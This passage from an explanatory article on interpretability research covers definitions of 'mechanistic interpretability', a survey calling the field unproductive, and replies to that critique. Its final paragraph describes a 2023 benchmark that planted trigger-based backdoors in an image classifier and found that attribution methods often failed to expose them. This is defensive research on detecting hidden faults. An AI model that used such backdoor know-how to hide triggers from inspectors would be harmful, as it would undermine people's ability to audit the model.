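| Broad technical | Any research on a network's insides | Labelling a unit from its top photographs |
| Narrow cultural | Work by people from the mechanistic community | *Zoom In* |
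| Broad cultural | All interpretability research | Any heatmap |

The vision examples in the table show that the name "mechanistic interpretability" now reveals little about a method. Bau and colleagues' ski-resort experiment meets the narrow technical definition, but it came from an MIT vision group. Researchers now use gradient-based attribution, which the term was coined to exclude, to find circuits. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that established NLP researchers increasingly use the name too, partly because it attracts students and funding. *Unboxing the Black Box*, however, reports that academics have not widely adopted it.

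### Did this research produce useful tools?

In *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), Räuker, Ho and colleagues reviewed more than 300 works on the insides of neural networks and called the state of interpretability research "largely unproductive". They wanted methods that engineers could use to find and fix faults, and benchmarks to show which methods worked. Their survey left out heatmaps, so they were mainly criticising the study of units, circuits and learned features.

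Their own survey contains some counterexamples. Researchers had used labelled units to discover unwanted biases in networks and identified units that could be removed to reduce bias. Zeiler and Fergus's improvement of AlexNet is an older example. These are real uses, but they are few for such a large literature, and most were by the people who had invented the method.

DARPA intended its programme to help users, and planned from the start to deliver a library of working tools that others could develop further. XAITK, a website for the programme's software, now hosts a collection. Collecting the methods in a library makes them easier to use, but it isn't evidence that they find faults.

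Another reply is that Räuker and colleagues applied the wrong standard. Carter and Olah had founded Distill on the view that human understanding is a purpose of science in itself, and knowing how a network detects curves can be worthwhile even if no engineer needs it. This defends the curve-detector research well, but it doesn't help researchers who justify their work by saying it will make AI systems safer, because that is a claim about usefulness.

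Two of the survey's authors, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, later built the kind of benchmark they had asked for. In 2023 they and their colleagues planted 12 faults in an ImageNet classifier, training it to give a particular wrong answer whenever a picture contained a certain trigger, such as a small sticker. They then checked whether interpretability methods revealed the triggers. They made the test easy for 16 attribution methods by supplying pictures that already contained the trigger, but the heatmaps still often failed to highlight it.
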